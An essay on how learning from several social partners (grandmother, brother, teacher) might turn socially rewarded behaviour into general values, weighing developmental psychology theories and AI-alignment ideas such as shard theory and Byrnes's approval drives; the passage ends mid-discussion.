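# How learning from many social partners could produce general human values

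## The proposal and the terms it needs

Socialisation is the process through which children take on the values, norms and habits of the people they grow up among. Grusec (2019), in *Principles of Effective Parenting*, gives parents the largest role because they have more time with a child and more control over her than anyone else. One family of explanations puts more weight on how many people a child has to get along with. In these explanations, children learn what to expect from each person and repeat whatever earns a good response. They keep what works with nearly everybody as a general value, such as honesty or fairness, while what works only with some people stays a habit for those people or becomes part of a role.

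Suppose a four-year-old girl spends her week with a grandmother, an older brother and a nursery teacher. All three are social partners, meaning people whose responses she experiences repeatedly. When she wrestles, her brother laughs and wrestles back, her grandmother tells her to stop, and her teacher makes her sit down. When she raises her hand before speaking, her teacher calls on her, her brother makes fun of her, and her grandmother doesn't notice. When she admits that she broke or lost something, the reactions are milder but all favorable: her grandmother thanks her, her teacher praises her, and her brother grumbles but lets her back into the game.

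After a year or two of learning from her grandmother, brother and teacher, a girl wrestles only with her brother and raises her hand only in class, but she owns up to anyone, even a babysitter she has just met. According to the proposal, owning up is becoming a value for her. It will have become one if, at thirty, she returns the extra change a shopkeeper gave her by mistake, even though her grandmother has died, her brother lives abroad and she has long forgotten her teacher. The three didn't have to agree about honesty or even mean to teach her anything.

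### Five claims

The story bundles together five claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Prediction is the claim that children learn to expect how particular people will respond. The girl can do this only if the responses are contingent, meaning they reliably follow a particular behaviour. If her grandmother's response depended on the grandmother's mood, the girl couldn't learn what to expect when she owned up.

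Under the reward claim, those responses also act as social rewards. A social reward is a response from another person, such as attention, a smile or praise, that makes the preceding behaviour more likely. Children receive these rewards less regularly than the claim suggests, so if reward does shape values, it does so irregularly. Grusec describes a study of hers in which mothers recorded for a month how they and others reacted when their children were spontaneously helpful or kind. The children were as likely to get no response as to get acknowledgement, approval or praise.

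The breadth claim is that behaviour which succeeds with several partners becomes stronger across more people and settings than behaviour which succeeds with one. This is different from a claim about the amount of reward. If the girl got more praise for owning up than for wrestling, any theory of reward would predict that she owns up more. The breadth claim is distinct only if ten rewards from three people carry over to a stranger better than ten rewards from one person. Human children have at least had several partners to learn from. According to a presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science, aunts, uncles, older siblings, grandparents and unrelated helpers have always cared for children alongside parents.

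Sorting concerns what the learned patterns become, and it needs three definitions. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, like the classroom rule about hands. A role is a pattern of behaviour that goes with a position or relationship, such as pupil or little sister. A general value is a lasting concern, such as honesty, that guides behaviour across people and settings. The claim is that partner-specific patterns become roles or remain habits with one person, while partner-general patterns become general values.

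The psychologist Judith Rich Harris came close to this in an article in The Psychologist. She proposed that one mental system collects data on specific individuals, while a separate socialisation system ignores individuals and "computes means", forming a prototype for each social category. In her version, though, children take on the norms of the category they identify with even if they never meet any of its members, so rewards from those members cannot be what teaches them the norms.

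The sorting claim also doesn't explain how values differ from conventions. Speaking the local language and using ordinary table manners work with nearly everyone the girl meets, yet few people would call either a value in the same sense as honesty. Grusec describes Elliot Turiel and his colleagues' distinction between moral transgressions, which harm someone, and breaches of convention, which only break an arbitrary rule. Counting how many partners approve is not enough to distinguish the two. The proposal needs something more, perhaps the kind of reason people give or the distress the child sees, and that addition may provide much of the explanation.

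It is also unclear which values the claim covers. Schwartz's widely used list of ten basic human values includes benevolence, but also power and hedonism, and it is hard to see why a range of social partners would reward a child for wanting power over them. Grusec reports surveys of representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54, in which benevolence consistently ranked highest and power lowest. We would expect roughly this order if people keep the values that most others welcome, but an inborn inclination to cooperate would also produce it.

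The last claim, persistence, is that what the girl learned lasts when her partners are gone. This is usually called internalisation, the change by which a standard that others first upheld comes to guide a person when nobody is there to reward or punish them. A person can know a standard without internalising it. An American Sociological Association page, which describes internalisation as taking norms, roles and values into one's own mind, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light even though he knows what others expect of him.

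No single author appears to hold all five claims. Harris contributes something like sorting, and the sociologist George Herbert Mead contributes the "generalized other", a person's idea of what the community as a whole expects. Shard theory, a hypothesis from AI alignment research, and the work of the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who draws on neuroscience, are relevant to how reward could create lasting motives. Some of the people whose ideas the proposal combines would reject it as a whole.

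### The update rule

Models of reward-based learning turn the reward claim into arithmetic. Let Q be the reward a child expects from a behaviour, r the reward that actually follows, and α (alpha) the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the expectation. After each experience:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old Q. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Say the girl expects nothing from owning up to her grandmother, so Q = 0. Her grandmother's thanks are worth 0.6 on some scale, and α = 0.5. The prediction error is 0.6, and half of that is added to Q, raising it to 0.3. If the same thanks follow next time, the error is only 0.3 and Q rises to 0.45. The steps keep shrinking as Q approaches 0.6, the point at which she fully expects the thanks and learns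 nothing more from them. To predict what she does, the model must also assume that she more often does the things with a higher Q.

Neuroscience gives the general idea some support. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts. The reward claim also assumes that praise and smiles feed into the same kind of learning as food or pain. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that this assumption is false, though they note that brain imaging has found similar regions processing material rewards and facial expressions.

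Their argument depends on extinction, the fading of a learned behaviour once its reward stops. The update rule produces this automatically, because when r is 0, a Q of 0.3 falls to 0.15, then to 0.075, and so on towards 0. This is sensible when a shop stops selling honey, since the honey-lover should stop going there, but it looks wrong for children. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box and then leaves, and a young writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences and later stops reading his work. We expect the toddler to keep trying and the writer to keep writing clearly, but a learner that only maximised social reward would drift back to indifference.

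These cases are imagined and rely on the reader's sense of what would happen. The paper also makes a historical point that is harder to dismiss. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers applied the principles of animal conditioning to raising children, and although later experiments did reinforce altruism, the field largely moved on to other explanations. Computer scientists were similarly disappointed when they let people train reward-maximising machines by reward and punishment, because the machines often unlearned what they had first been taught.

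A defender of the proposal can reply that someone who lives among many people will rarely go long without meeting a person who responds well to honesty, so the rewards that update her Q are never an unbroken run of zeros. This may well explain a good deal of adult decency, but it does so through continued reward from new partners, not internalisation. The two explanations predict different behaviour when nobody is watching and nobody will find out, so behaviour in private matters more to the persistence claim than behaviour in company.

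How long learning survives also depends on how the learner stores the past. With a fixed α, a long history gives no protection. Once Q has settled at 0.6, a single unrewarded confession halves it, whether the girl has heard twenty thank-yous or two thousand. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an artificial agent that stores the past differently. The agent must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and it keeps a running count of how often its surroundings have rewarded each choice in each situation. When humans supply the rewards, the agent comes to match the trade-offs they reward. Later training that rewards only the task can reverse this, but the deeper the earlier socialisation, the more training the reversal takes. This protection is weaker if the agent's memory is finite. The model doesn't show that children keep such counts,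 but it does show that a theory can explain how a pattern is acquired without explaining how it is retained.

### Two meanings of "value"

In reward learning, Q is called a "value". Ho and colleagues use the word for the average future reward that a learner predicts from an action or situation, which, unlike the one-step Q above, takes later consequences into account. Grusec uses it in a sense closer to the everyday one, for beliefs that carry emotion and motivate behaviour, so a person who values honesty reacts emotionally to dishonesty and is motivated to act.

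Because "value" has two meanings here, the flaw in the following argument is easy to miss: the girl has learned a high value for owning up, so she values honesty, so social reward produces values. The first claim is about a prediction of reward, and the second is about a lasting concern. The proposal has to explain how one leads to the other, and treating them as the same thing assumes what it has to explain. It is safer to call Q "expected reward" and keep "general value" for the lasting concern.

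The difference shows up in behaviour. Suppose the girl discovers that a certain lie pleases her grandmother more than the truth does. If she has been telling the truth only because she expects to be thanked, she should switch to the lie immediately. A child who cares about honesty should at least hesitate, and should sometimes tell the truth even when she would gain more by lying.

Some evidence suggests that people can come to care about what they already do. Grusec cites a six-month study of 10- to 12-year-olds by Vecchione and colleagues, in which behaviour predicted later changes in values somewhat more strongly than values predicted later changes in behaviour. The children seem to have adjusted their values to fit what they were already doing. This makes it more plausible that habits can become values, but it leaves open whether social reward started the habits.

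### Three rival explanations

The most obvious alternative is that social motives are inborn. The girl owns up to everybody because she already wants to be close to people and dislikes hurting them, and the three partners only give her occasions to show it. A commenter in the online discussion of *Nature less than nurture for AIs* argues that children learn to play well with one another because they have a drive to play, which no adult has to supply. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes also calls it a mistake to think that a loving human family is all a machine would need to turn out well.

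Genetic evidence gives this rival some support. Grusec reports a study of seven-year-old Israeli twins, who rated the importance of values shown in cartoons. Genes had a significant influence on several groups of values, including benevolence and universalism (a commitment to equality and justice for all), and so did experiences that the twins did not share. Openness to change showed no genetic influence at that age. The proposal can accept much of this. It needs an inborn element anyway, since a smile cannot reward a child who does not care about smiles. The two accounts disagree about whether children start with only a liking for friendly responses or with a concern for other people that is already close to a value.

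A second rival is inference about rules and intentions. Ho and colleagues favour this explanation, in which the child treats praise as a message about which actions are good and asks what the person giving it means. Several partners would still help her, but by providing more evidence about the same rule rather than by being separate sources of reward. Inference can also be quick, since a single clear case might be enough, and a child who thought the praise insincere could ignore it however pleasant it felt. Inference and reinforcement learning may well operate together. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, describes research on moral learning as concerned with both reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference, in which a learner revises her beliefs according to how well they explain the evidence.

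The third is imitation and instruction. Bandura, in *Social Learning Theory*, argued that people can acquire large, integrated pieces of behaviour by watching others rather than by trial and error, and that seeing someone else punished can be enough to deter them from doing the same. Grusec divides socialisation into five domains: protection, reciprocity, control, guided learning and group participation. Deliberate reward and punishment belong only to control. Guided learning includes a father talking with his daughter about a homeless man they have passed, and group participation includes a family walking the dogs together at an animal shelter. Language may matter even more if, as the essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes, values are mainly linguistic concepts that people absorb largely through language, with reward only partly tying them to behaviour. Its author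 warns that the account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

Learning from other people's behaviour need not involve inferring what they think, either. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulated artificial learners gathering rewards in an environment where they could watch an expert. Those that learned the worth of actions directly from the expert's behaviour, with no model of its thinking, continued to perform well after the expert had gone. The environment still rewarded them, so the result does not show that learned behaviour persists without reward. But it does mean that behaviour which continues after a teacher leaves is not by itself evidence that the teacher's approval produced it.

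The explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026) found that, in Latino families, children aged four to seven were more likely to be generous if their caregivers held strong values about kindness towards others. The caregivers may have rewarded generosity, passed on genes that favour it, made the rule easy to work out, or been generous in front of their children. A study could isolate the proposed explanation by varying how many people respond to a behaviour while keeping the total reward the same and giving every child the same instructions and examples to copy.

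## Theories of why several social partners matter

Such a study would be worth running only if we had reason to expect three people to teach a child something that one person cannot. Mead, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, the anthropologists Sarah Blaffer Hrdy and Judith Burkart, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky try to explain how other people's reactions become a child's own standards. They disagree about how much reward contributes to this process, and Tomasello's and Minsky's explanations could work with a single partner.

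### Learning everyone's part

Mead's account in *Mind, Self and Society* (1934) begins with a child who pretends to be a mother, a teacher or a policeman, often playing both sides of the exchange. He offers himself something and then buys it, or arrests himself. Through this play, he begins to react to his own behaviour as others would. But he changes parts on a whim, and what he does as a teacher has no bearing on what he does a minute later as a policeman.

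In an organised game, the roles depend on one another. Hide-and-seek has only two roles, the hunter and the hunted, but a child who joins a baseball team has to know what everyone else is going to do before he can play his own position. At times he has to keep three or four players in mind at once, such as the one about to throw the ball and the one about to catch it. He knows from the rules which responses he can demand of the others and which they can demand of him.

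Mead calls this organised set of expectations the generalized other. For a player it is the team, and for an adult it can be a whole community. To form it, the child must know what each team-mate thinks of him and also adopt their attitude to their shared activity, so that he can judge his own throw as the team would. Once he has a self of this kind, he can keep it without company. Mead imagines a person in solitary confinement for life who can still talk to himself as he used to talk with others.

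Mead also treats moral principles as shared responses. A man who says "this is my property" counts on a response that he and everyone else in his community share, since he has to respect their property too. A dog guarding a bone, by contrast, fights off its rivals without taking their point of view. Mead distinguishes principles from habits such as the intonation of one's voice, which a speaker usually doesn't notice. This may help explain why an accent is not a value, but it doesn't separate values from table manners, which people do notice.

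Mead offers illustrations, not experiments. His exact wording deserves some caution because the book is a posthumous compilation of student notes and selections from unpublished manuscripts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*.

Tomasello takes much from Mead but starts with two people instead of a team. In *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality* (2019), he points out that if one person climbs a tree and happens to knock down apples that another person gathers, neither has a role. If they set out to collect apples together, one is the climber and the other is the gatherer. In his view, roles exist only within an activity that its participants understand as something "we" are doing. Rolling a ball back and forth with a parent may already be such an activity.

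Working together in this way shows a child that both partners are necessary and that they could swap places. It also shows her that the standards for each role apply to whoever fills it, so no climber should wander off halfway. Tomasello argues that by about age three, children therefore see a partner as someone who deserves as much as they do, and have their first norms. When two people commit to a task, each accepts that "we" may reproach whichever of them fails to do her part. A child who shirks can then agree that she deserves the reproach, and not merely want to avoid it.

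Several experiments with three-year-olds fit this account. In one, two children worked on a joint task and one unexpectedly got her reward early. Most of the children who got their reward early kept working until their partner had one too. Children helped less often when a partner asked for help outside a collaboration. In another experiment, working together left one child with three rewards and the other with one. The vast majority of children with three gave one up to make the shares equal, but children who had not collaborated did not. Chimpanzees left with their reward in the first situation and almost never shared in the second.

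A general fondness for other children would not by itself explain why three-year-olds share more after working together. Other experiments support the idea that children understand roles as interchangeable. Three-year-olds who had played one role in a two-person game were better at the other role than children new to the game, but chimpanzees did not benefit from having played the first role. Children of that age also protest when a partner neglects her role, often using words such as "should" or "must". But these experiments studied pairs, so they are not evidence that the number of partners matters.

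Norms between two people then have to become norms for a whole community. Tomasello treats a culture as one large collaboration whose members know its practices, know that the others know them, and can therefore cooperate even with strangers. The most basic role in this collaboration is being a group member. He admits he has given no evidence that people need to play roles in small collaborations before they can play larger social roles.

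Tomasello also separates caring about one's reputation from having a moral identity. Five-year-olds help another child more and steal from her less when a peer is watching, which he calls strategic. A child has a moral identity when she judges herself by the standards that "we" apply to everyone. Part of his evidence comes from guilt in three-year-olds. Those who thought they had harmed someone by breaking a toy tried much harder to repair the damage than those whose accident had harmed nobody. They evidently cared about more than the toy, although they may also have been trying to avoid the other person's anger.

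### Winning over carers who can refuse

Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, start with an infant who needs food. A chimpanzee mother holds her newborn constantly, so the infant has little need to attract anyone else. Hrdy and Burkart argue that our ancestors' children came to mature more slowly and need more food, while births came closer together. They hypothesize that by about two million years ago, mothers increasingly relied on alloparents, people other than the parents who help care for a child. Among other primates, only marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys of the Americas, have alloparents who do much of the feeding.

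This help was conditional, since a grandmother or an older cousin could turn away if she was in poor condition or had something better to do. A mother with little support might also give up on an infant. Babies therefore had to win people over. Hrdy and Burkart call a baby's behavior "ingratiating" if it makes people more likely to choose that baby for attention or food. Babies had reason to repeat a smile or a babble that brought them company or something to eat. Hrdy and Burkart describe this reward as intermittent, which fits the patchy responses recorded by the mothers in Grusec's study. As babies grew, they learned to track what their carers intended and liked, and in time they took on those preferences.

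Hrdy and Burkart claim that, within a single lifetime, the rewards of winning people over bring out abilities that an infant would otherwise never develop. They also claim that infants who were better at winning people over survived more often, so later generations were born with more of this ability.

The difference matters for the breadth claim. If children mostly learn to attend to other people's wishes, a child raised by one devoted parent alone should be less attentive to them than a child with half a dozen carers, which is about how many people Aka infants in Central Africa become attached to. If selection has already made children attentive, both may be eager to please from the start, and the number of carers may make little difference.

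Learning within a lifetime is easier to study than selection. Captive chimpanzees that grow up with responsive human carers as well as their mothers become more eager to help others than wild chimpanzees are. Human-reared chimpanzees also learn to point at what they want, which wild apes almost never do. Selection could hardly have produced these differences within one lifetime. But these animals had human company as well as extra carers, and either could explain the differences.

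Hrdy and Burkart also cite a study in which five-year-olds had to explain a computer game to an unseen partner. Those who had spent more days in daycare before age four were more likely to adjust their explanations when they believed the partner was a toddler. The study is correlational, and it measured attention to what other people know, which a child could have without sharing any of their values.

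Hrdy and Burkart base their claim about generations on comparisons between living species. They present the argument as a thought experiment and call their reconstruction "inevitably speculative".

Evidence from marmosets only partly supports the account. Marmosets grow up with several helpers who feed them, and their calls mature faster when they get reliable feedback, but they don't help more when others are watching. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that marmosets may be unable to represent how they appear to others, whereas our ancestors already had the intelligence of great apes. So even on this account, several carers and conditional rewards are not enough to produce a conscience. The child also needs some ability to see herself from outside, an ability that Mead and Tomasello set out to explain.

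### Praise that changes goals

Minsky thinks that social reward can change what a child wants, which other rewards can't do. In *Attachments and Goals* (2005), a draft of part of his book *The Emotion Machine*, a girl named Carol is making a pretend cake out of mud. She fails to fill a cup with a fork, then succeeds with a spoon, and so learns a better method. When a stranger scolds her, she runs to find her mother and perhaps learns to avoid the place. When her mother scolds her for the mess, she feels ashamed and concludes that she should not have wanted to play with mud. If her mother had praised her, she would have felt proud and wanted to play with mud more.

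Minsky claims that, in general, success and failure change a person's methods, whereas praise and blame from someone she is attached to change her goals. He calls the people she is attached to "imprimers", after the imprinting that leads a newly hatched gosling to follow the first large moving object it sees. In the mechanism he sketches, praise makes a goal more important to her only if it comes from an imprimer. A child whose goals shifted whenever anyone praised her would be easy for strangers to exploit, so he expects evolution to have favoured children who could resist such influence.

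Minsky's theory is a direct attempt to explain how expected reward could lead to a lasting concern. A mother's praise would change what Carol considers worth doing, as well as raise the reward she expects from playing with mud. But a child who had only learned to expect a scolding would also stop playing with mud, at least near her mother. To distinguish this from a change in values, we would have to find out whether Carol has lost the wish to play with mud or is hiding it. Minsky reports no such test, and he knew of no brain research that had identified the mechanism. He warns that these are only his theories and might be wrong.

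Drawing on the psychologist John Bowlby, Minsky thinks attachment depends mostly on how quickly and intensely a person responds to the child, and less on physical care. Other children can therefore be imprimers, the people to whom a child is attached. As she gets older, the child builds mental models of her imprimers and uses them to predict how they would react to what she has done or is thinking of doing. Minsky thinks this is what people call conscience. If she gains control of the same mechanism, she can praise or blame herself, and she may eventually replace the values she started with.

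### What the accounts assert and where they conflict

Each account supports some of the five claims and leaves others out.

| Claim | Mead | Tomasello | Hrdy and Burkart | Minsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes: a player must know what the others will do | Yes: partners expect each other to fill their roles | Yes: infants learn what wins carers over | Yes: children predict how an absent imprimer would react |
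| Reward | No part in the explanation | Minor: reproach matters mainly because the child accepts it | Central, especially in infancy | Central, but only from imprimers |
| Breadth | In part: a wider society needs more general standards | No: one partner can be enough | In part: several carers make a child more attentive to others | No: one imprimer can be enough |
| Sorting | In part: people have different selves for different groups, and principles common to the community | In part: standards belong to roles, including that of group member | No | No |
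| Persistence | Yes: a person can judge himself when alone | Yes: through moral identity | Yes, with little detail on how | Yes: through mental models of imprimers |

The theories conflict most sharply over the role of reward. Hrdy and Burkart think that children first learn to please people because they are rewarded for it. Mead describes how the generalized other develops without mentioning reward, and Tomasello holds that a reproach works because the child shares the judgement behind it.

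These theories could all be right, but about different ages. Hrdy and Burkart deal mostly with infancy, Tomasello with children from about one to five, and Mead with children old enough for team games. Reward could make a baby attentive to people, and shared activities could later teach the child standards. I find no contradiction in that sequence, but it would make the reward claim less important.

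The girl's grandmother, brother and teacher would have taught her to care about people by rewarding her when she was small. Their later thanks for owning up would not be what made her value honesty.

Tomasello's view of roles also conflicts with the sorting claim, which ties a role to particular partners. Tomasello ties a role to an activity instead, with standards that hold whoever the partners are. The two views usually imply the same behavior, because people tend to do particular things with particular partners, but they differ when a girl's mother is also her teacher. The girl should treat her mother much the same at school and at home if she learns a separate set of habits for each person, but she should raise her hand in class and not at dinner if she learns a role for each activity.

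### Why one standard and not several

The proposal holds that several partners matter because what they welcome overlaps. Mead comes closest to this when he describes principles as attitudes that all members of a community acknowledge, but he explains the agreement by a common purpose. Players on a team want the same thing, so their expectations fit together and a child can hold them all without contradiction. A grandmother, a brother and a nursery teacher may have no such common purpose. Mead also assumes that the group exists before the self does, so the child finds much of the agreement already in place.

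Mead recognizes that people belong to more than one group. "We are one thing to one man and another to another," he says, and he considers a degree of multiple personality normal. He thinks the unity of a self reflects the unity of the society around it, which implies that a child in a divided society may develop a divided self.

In *George Herbert Mead and the Unity of the Self*, Aboulafia asks how the selves that belong to different groups fit together. In lectures on social psychology, Mead spoke of a tendency to combine them, so that "citizen" might include several other selves. Aboulafia also finds in Mead the implicit but underdeveloped idea that people unify their selves by making a life story out of them. But a life story can connect different standards without reconciling them, since someone can give a coherent account of being honest with friends and dishonest with customers.

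Mead's remark that a wider society needs more universal ideas is more useful for the breadth claim. Someone who deals with many kinds of people needs standards that all of them can understand. The number and variety of partners would then matter, but for reasons unrelated to reward. However, Mead also says that the morale of a game may have a greater hold on a child than that of his family or community, so the standards of a wider circle are not necessarily stronger.

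Tomasello can easily explain agreement within a single activity, since the standards of a role are the same for everyone. To explain agreement across activities, he relies on a ranking of values that the community shares. A child who hasn't put her toys away can say she was helping her baby brother, who was in trouble, and the excuse works because everyone agrees that a baby in need comes first. Being tired is a much weaker excuse. Tomasello thinks children know roughly how this ranking works some time after they turn five.

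A shared ranking of values exists only if the people around the child already agree. Tomasello doesn't explain which "we" she should judge herself by if her grandmother puts obedience first and her teacher puts honesty first. He does suggest at the end that people construct an objective moral world as a kind of explanation for the conflicting perspectives and values they meet. A child who did this would be looking for a rule behind the disagreements, which is closer to inference than to learning from reward.

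Hrdy and Burkart's account suggests that a child with several carers is more likely to learn several standards than one. A child who does well by pleasing people should learn to please each of them differently, and children of three or four already use flattery to win goodwill. They expect the wish to conform to lead children towards group norms, "whatever standards prevail". The child will probably adopt a standard that her carers share, but the account gives no reason why she should settle on one if their standards differ.

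Hrdy and Burkart do not claim that ingratiation makes people fair or generous. They think this probably depends more on circumstances and immediate goals. They cite an experiment in which adults imagined choosing a jury and preferred either moral or immoral people, depending on whether they were acting for the defence or the prosecution.

Minsky argues that a child with one imprimer, or with several whose values are similar, can learn fairly easily what they will approve of. If their values conflict, the child may find it hard to decide which goals to prioritize, or may take on so many ambitions that few develop well. Minsky also sees an advantage in having varied models, because everyone eventually has to deal with people who think differently, and such models may help.

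In his view, a person's values become consistent because she needs to rely on herself. People can't carry out a long plan without some idea of what they will do tomorrow. They therefore describe themselves with simple traits, such as "tidy", use these descriptions to make plans, and train themselves to fit them. A girl who thinks of herself as honest could become honest with everyone, including people who never rewarded her for it. This could produce one standard even from partners who disagree, but it leaves open whose standard that would be.

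Having more partners could also do harm. Minsky recalls a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. Playing stronger opponents made the program better and playing weaker ones made it worse, until Samuel let it play only against transcripts of championship games. Minsky compares this with parents who try to keep their children from becoming attached to people of dubious character. He could find no studies of how having several imprimers (the people a child is attached to) affects a person in the long term.

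## Theories of how social reward becomes a value

Minsky thought that praise from the right person could change what a child wants, but he had no evidence for a mechanism. Several later writers have tried to describe one, and some of the most detailed attempts come from AI safety researchers who study children because humans are the only general intelligences known to have developed human values.

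### Credit for the thoughts before a reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, uses a friend's smile as an example. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward centre. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Computer scientists call this step credit assignment. It creates what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. When the friend is next nearby, the "friendship-shard" pushes her towards spending time with him.

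Pope and Turner keep the inborn part of the theory simple because they doubt that genes could specify much more. A child learns the concept of death through experience, and the concept probably won't end up in the same place in every brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes her afraid. Genes can specify rewards for things that are easier to detect, such as a sweet taste, and she learns the rest.

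*shard theory is it true for humans* retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, to move around to find it, and to work out where it might be. If several shards are active at once, each affects which plan wins, a process that Pope and Turner compare to bidding. The juice-shard bids for the kinds of plans that used to lead to juice, while a friendship-shard might bid for staying with a friend in another room. Biologists have described something similar in the lamprey, a jawless fish in which regions of the brain compete for control of the muscles and the strongest bid wins. But the lamprey's bids are for things like fleeing and mating, so they are weak evidence that human values work this way.

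Under shard theory, what a person learns from a reward depends on what they were thinking when they got it. In an example from discussions of the theory, a writer's friend John compliments him on an essay. If the writer thinks "this feels good because John complimented me", he becomes more likely to seek approval from John and others. If he is instead thinking about how hard he worked to explain something clearly, the compliment might make him care more about clear explanations.

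The four-year-old who owns up to her grandmother is in the same position. Her grandmother's thanks might strengthen either the thought "Grandma likes it when I tell her" or the thought "I said what really happened". Only the second would do much to help her tell the truth to a stranger.

This suggests one way that several partners could matter, although the smile example involves only one friend. If the girl's grandmother, brother and teacher all respond well when she owns up, her thoughts about each person differ, but the thought of owning up is there every time. Ten rewards from her grandmother would strengthen that thought as often as ten rewards from all three people. Having several partners therefore matters only if thoughts compete for credit, so that a thought present every time takes credit away from thoughts that are present only sometimes.

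The theory isn't yet precise enough to settle whether they do. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, states that the programme aims to explain how the pattern of rewards a learner receives relates to the values it learns, which is the relationship the breadth claim describes. But an early reader of Pope and Turner's essay pointed out that the theory needed a mathematical definition of a shard before it could make specific predictions. Another complained that most of its true claims had already appeared in other fields, and that its claim about genes was confused.

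### Drives for sympathy and approval

Byrnes agrees that a child learns most of what she knows and wants, but he thinks she is born with more social machinery. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world and a sense of what is worth doing. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes thinks it contains dozens of others.

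In 2025 he described two that concern other people. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when someone she likes is happy and bad when that person suffers. Approval Reward makes her feel good when someone she likes has positive feelings about her or what she is doing, and bad when those feelings are negative. He traces both to a single circuit, which can also produce the opposite response, so that the suffering of someone she sees as an enemy can please her.

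Byrnes thinks how much approval is worth depends on how far the person receiving it sees the other as a friend and on how much is at stake in the encounter, so approval from "friends and idols" counts most. For example, thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and to ignore, or deliberately flout, the norms of forty-year-olds.

If Byrnes is right, the breadth claim can't depend on the number of partners alone. Ten neighbours whose opinion a girl doesn't care about might influence her less than one cousin she admires. Minsky reached a similar conclusion about imprimers, but in Byrnes's version influence comes in degrees and can change as the child grows up. A teenager could even find a behaviour less attractive because all the adults around her welcome it.

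Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain internalisation. He thinks that imagining a friend's approval produces a faint version of the reward. Because this is so easy, people get into the habit of imagining how others see them, perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks the resulting feeling is sometimes pride. For example, someone whose friends admire baggy jeans enjoys wearing them even when none of those friends can see her.

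The habit shapes which motives a person regards as her own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a weakness, and use willpower to walk instead of read. Among bookish friends, it would be the other way round. The habit therefore affects what she wants to want, not only how much reward she expects.

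At thirty, the girl might return the shopkeeper's extra change because she briefly imagines what her friends would think of her. Her grandmother's death wouldn't remove this motive, because it depends on the people she admires now. But Byrnes notes that such people can value ruthlessness as easily as honesty, so her own value could shift if her friends changed.

Byrnes also argues that Alice will feel some reluctance to do something her friend Bob would dislike even if she is sure he will never find out, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which she got caught. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't make the anxiety go away. But the reluctance may be very small, and he sees reasons to expect Alice to break the norm once she is confident of getting away with it.

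Approval can explain why people follow norms, but a reader asked why anyone would punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could start without norms. For example, two sisters who want different dinners might make each other's evening worse and get angry. People notice that anger usually means someone dislikes what another person is doing. Anger at a liar can then show an admired friend that one values honesty. The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes could explain how people come to see each other as friends or enemies.

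All this is speculative. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would register friend and enemy.

### Who controls the reward

Byrnes thinks approval is powerful, but he doubts that parents can use it to give children the values the parents want. Whether praise feels good depends on the child's own drives. Byrnes compares praise with the private pleasure a child may take in a defiant thought. That pleasure comes exactly when the thought does, whereas praise may sometimes follow the wrong behaviour, and the child might even dislike it. As an illustration, the pleasure might come 3,000 times a day and praise only a few times.

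Byrnes also doubts that what children learn from their parents usually lasts, because he thinks people go on learning. He rejects "RL learn-then-get-stuck" (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward), the view that a child picks up patterns in childhood and keeps them for life. In his account, a girl learns what feels best around her parents when she is with them, what feels best around friends when she is with friends, and later what feels best in adult society. The habits that worked with her parents need not spread to everyone else, and Byrnes notes that people can have very different personalities with their families and with their friends.

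To support continuous learning, he cites evidence from twin and adoption studies that parenting has little lasting effect on adult personality, and large changes in public opinion, such as the growth of support for gay marriage in the United States. He also argues from experience that if something you did throughout childhood makes you miserable and embarrassed today, and again tomorrow, you probably won't try it a tenth time. He allows for exceptions such as regional accents, which often persist, perhaps because part of the cortex nearly stops learning after childhood. Phobias can also persist, because the fear changes the reward itself, so each new encounter really is unpleasant.

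The shift in public opinion shows that adults can change their values, which few people who emphasize childhood would deny, but it doesn't show that adults change theirs as readily as children do.

A late 2025 post on LessWrong defends the importance of childhood and compares thinking with walking, which each infant has to learn through trial and error. A modern child gets much of what she wants through the approval of parents, teachers and peers, so she learns ways of thinking that win their approval. What people reward may differ from what they say they value. A parent with an explosive temper may teach a child to be unobtrusive, and one who pays attention only to bad behaviour may be encouraging it. The post also describes a boy from the Soviet Union who burst into tears when his friend's mother left the two boys in the car while she bought something, because he expected shopping to take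 hours.

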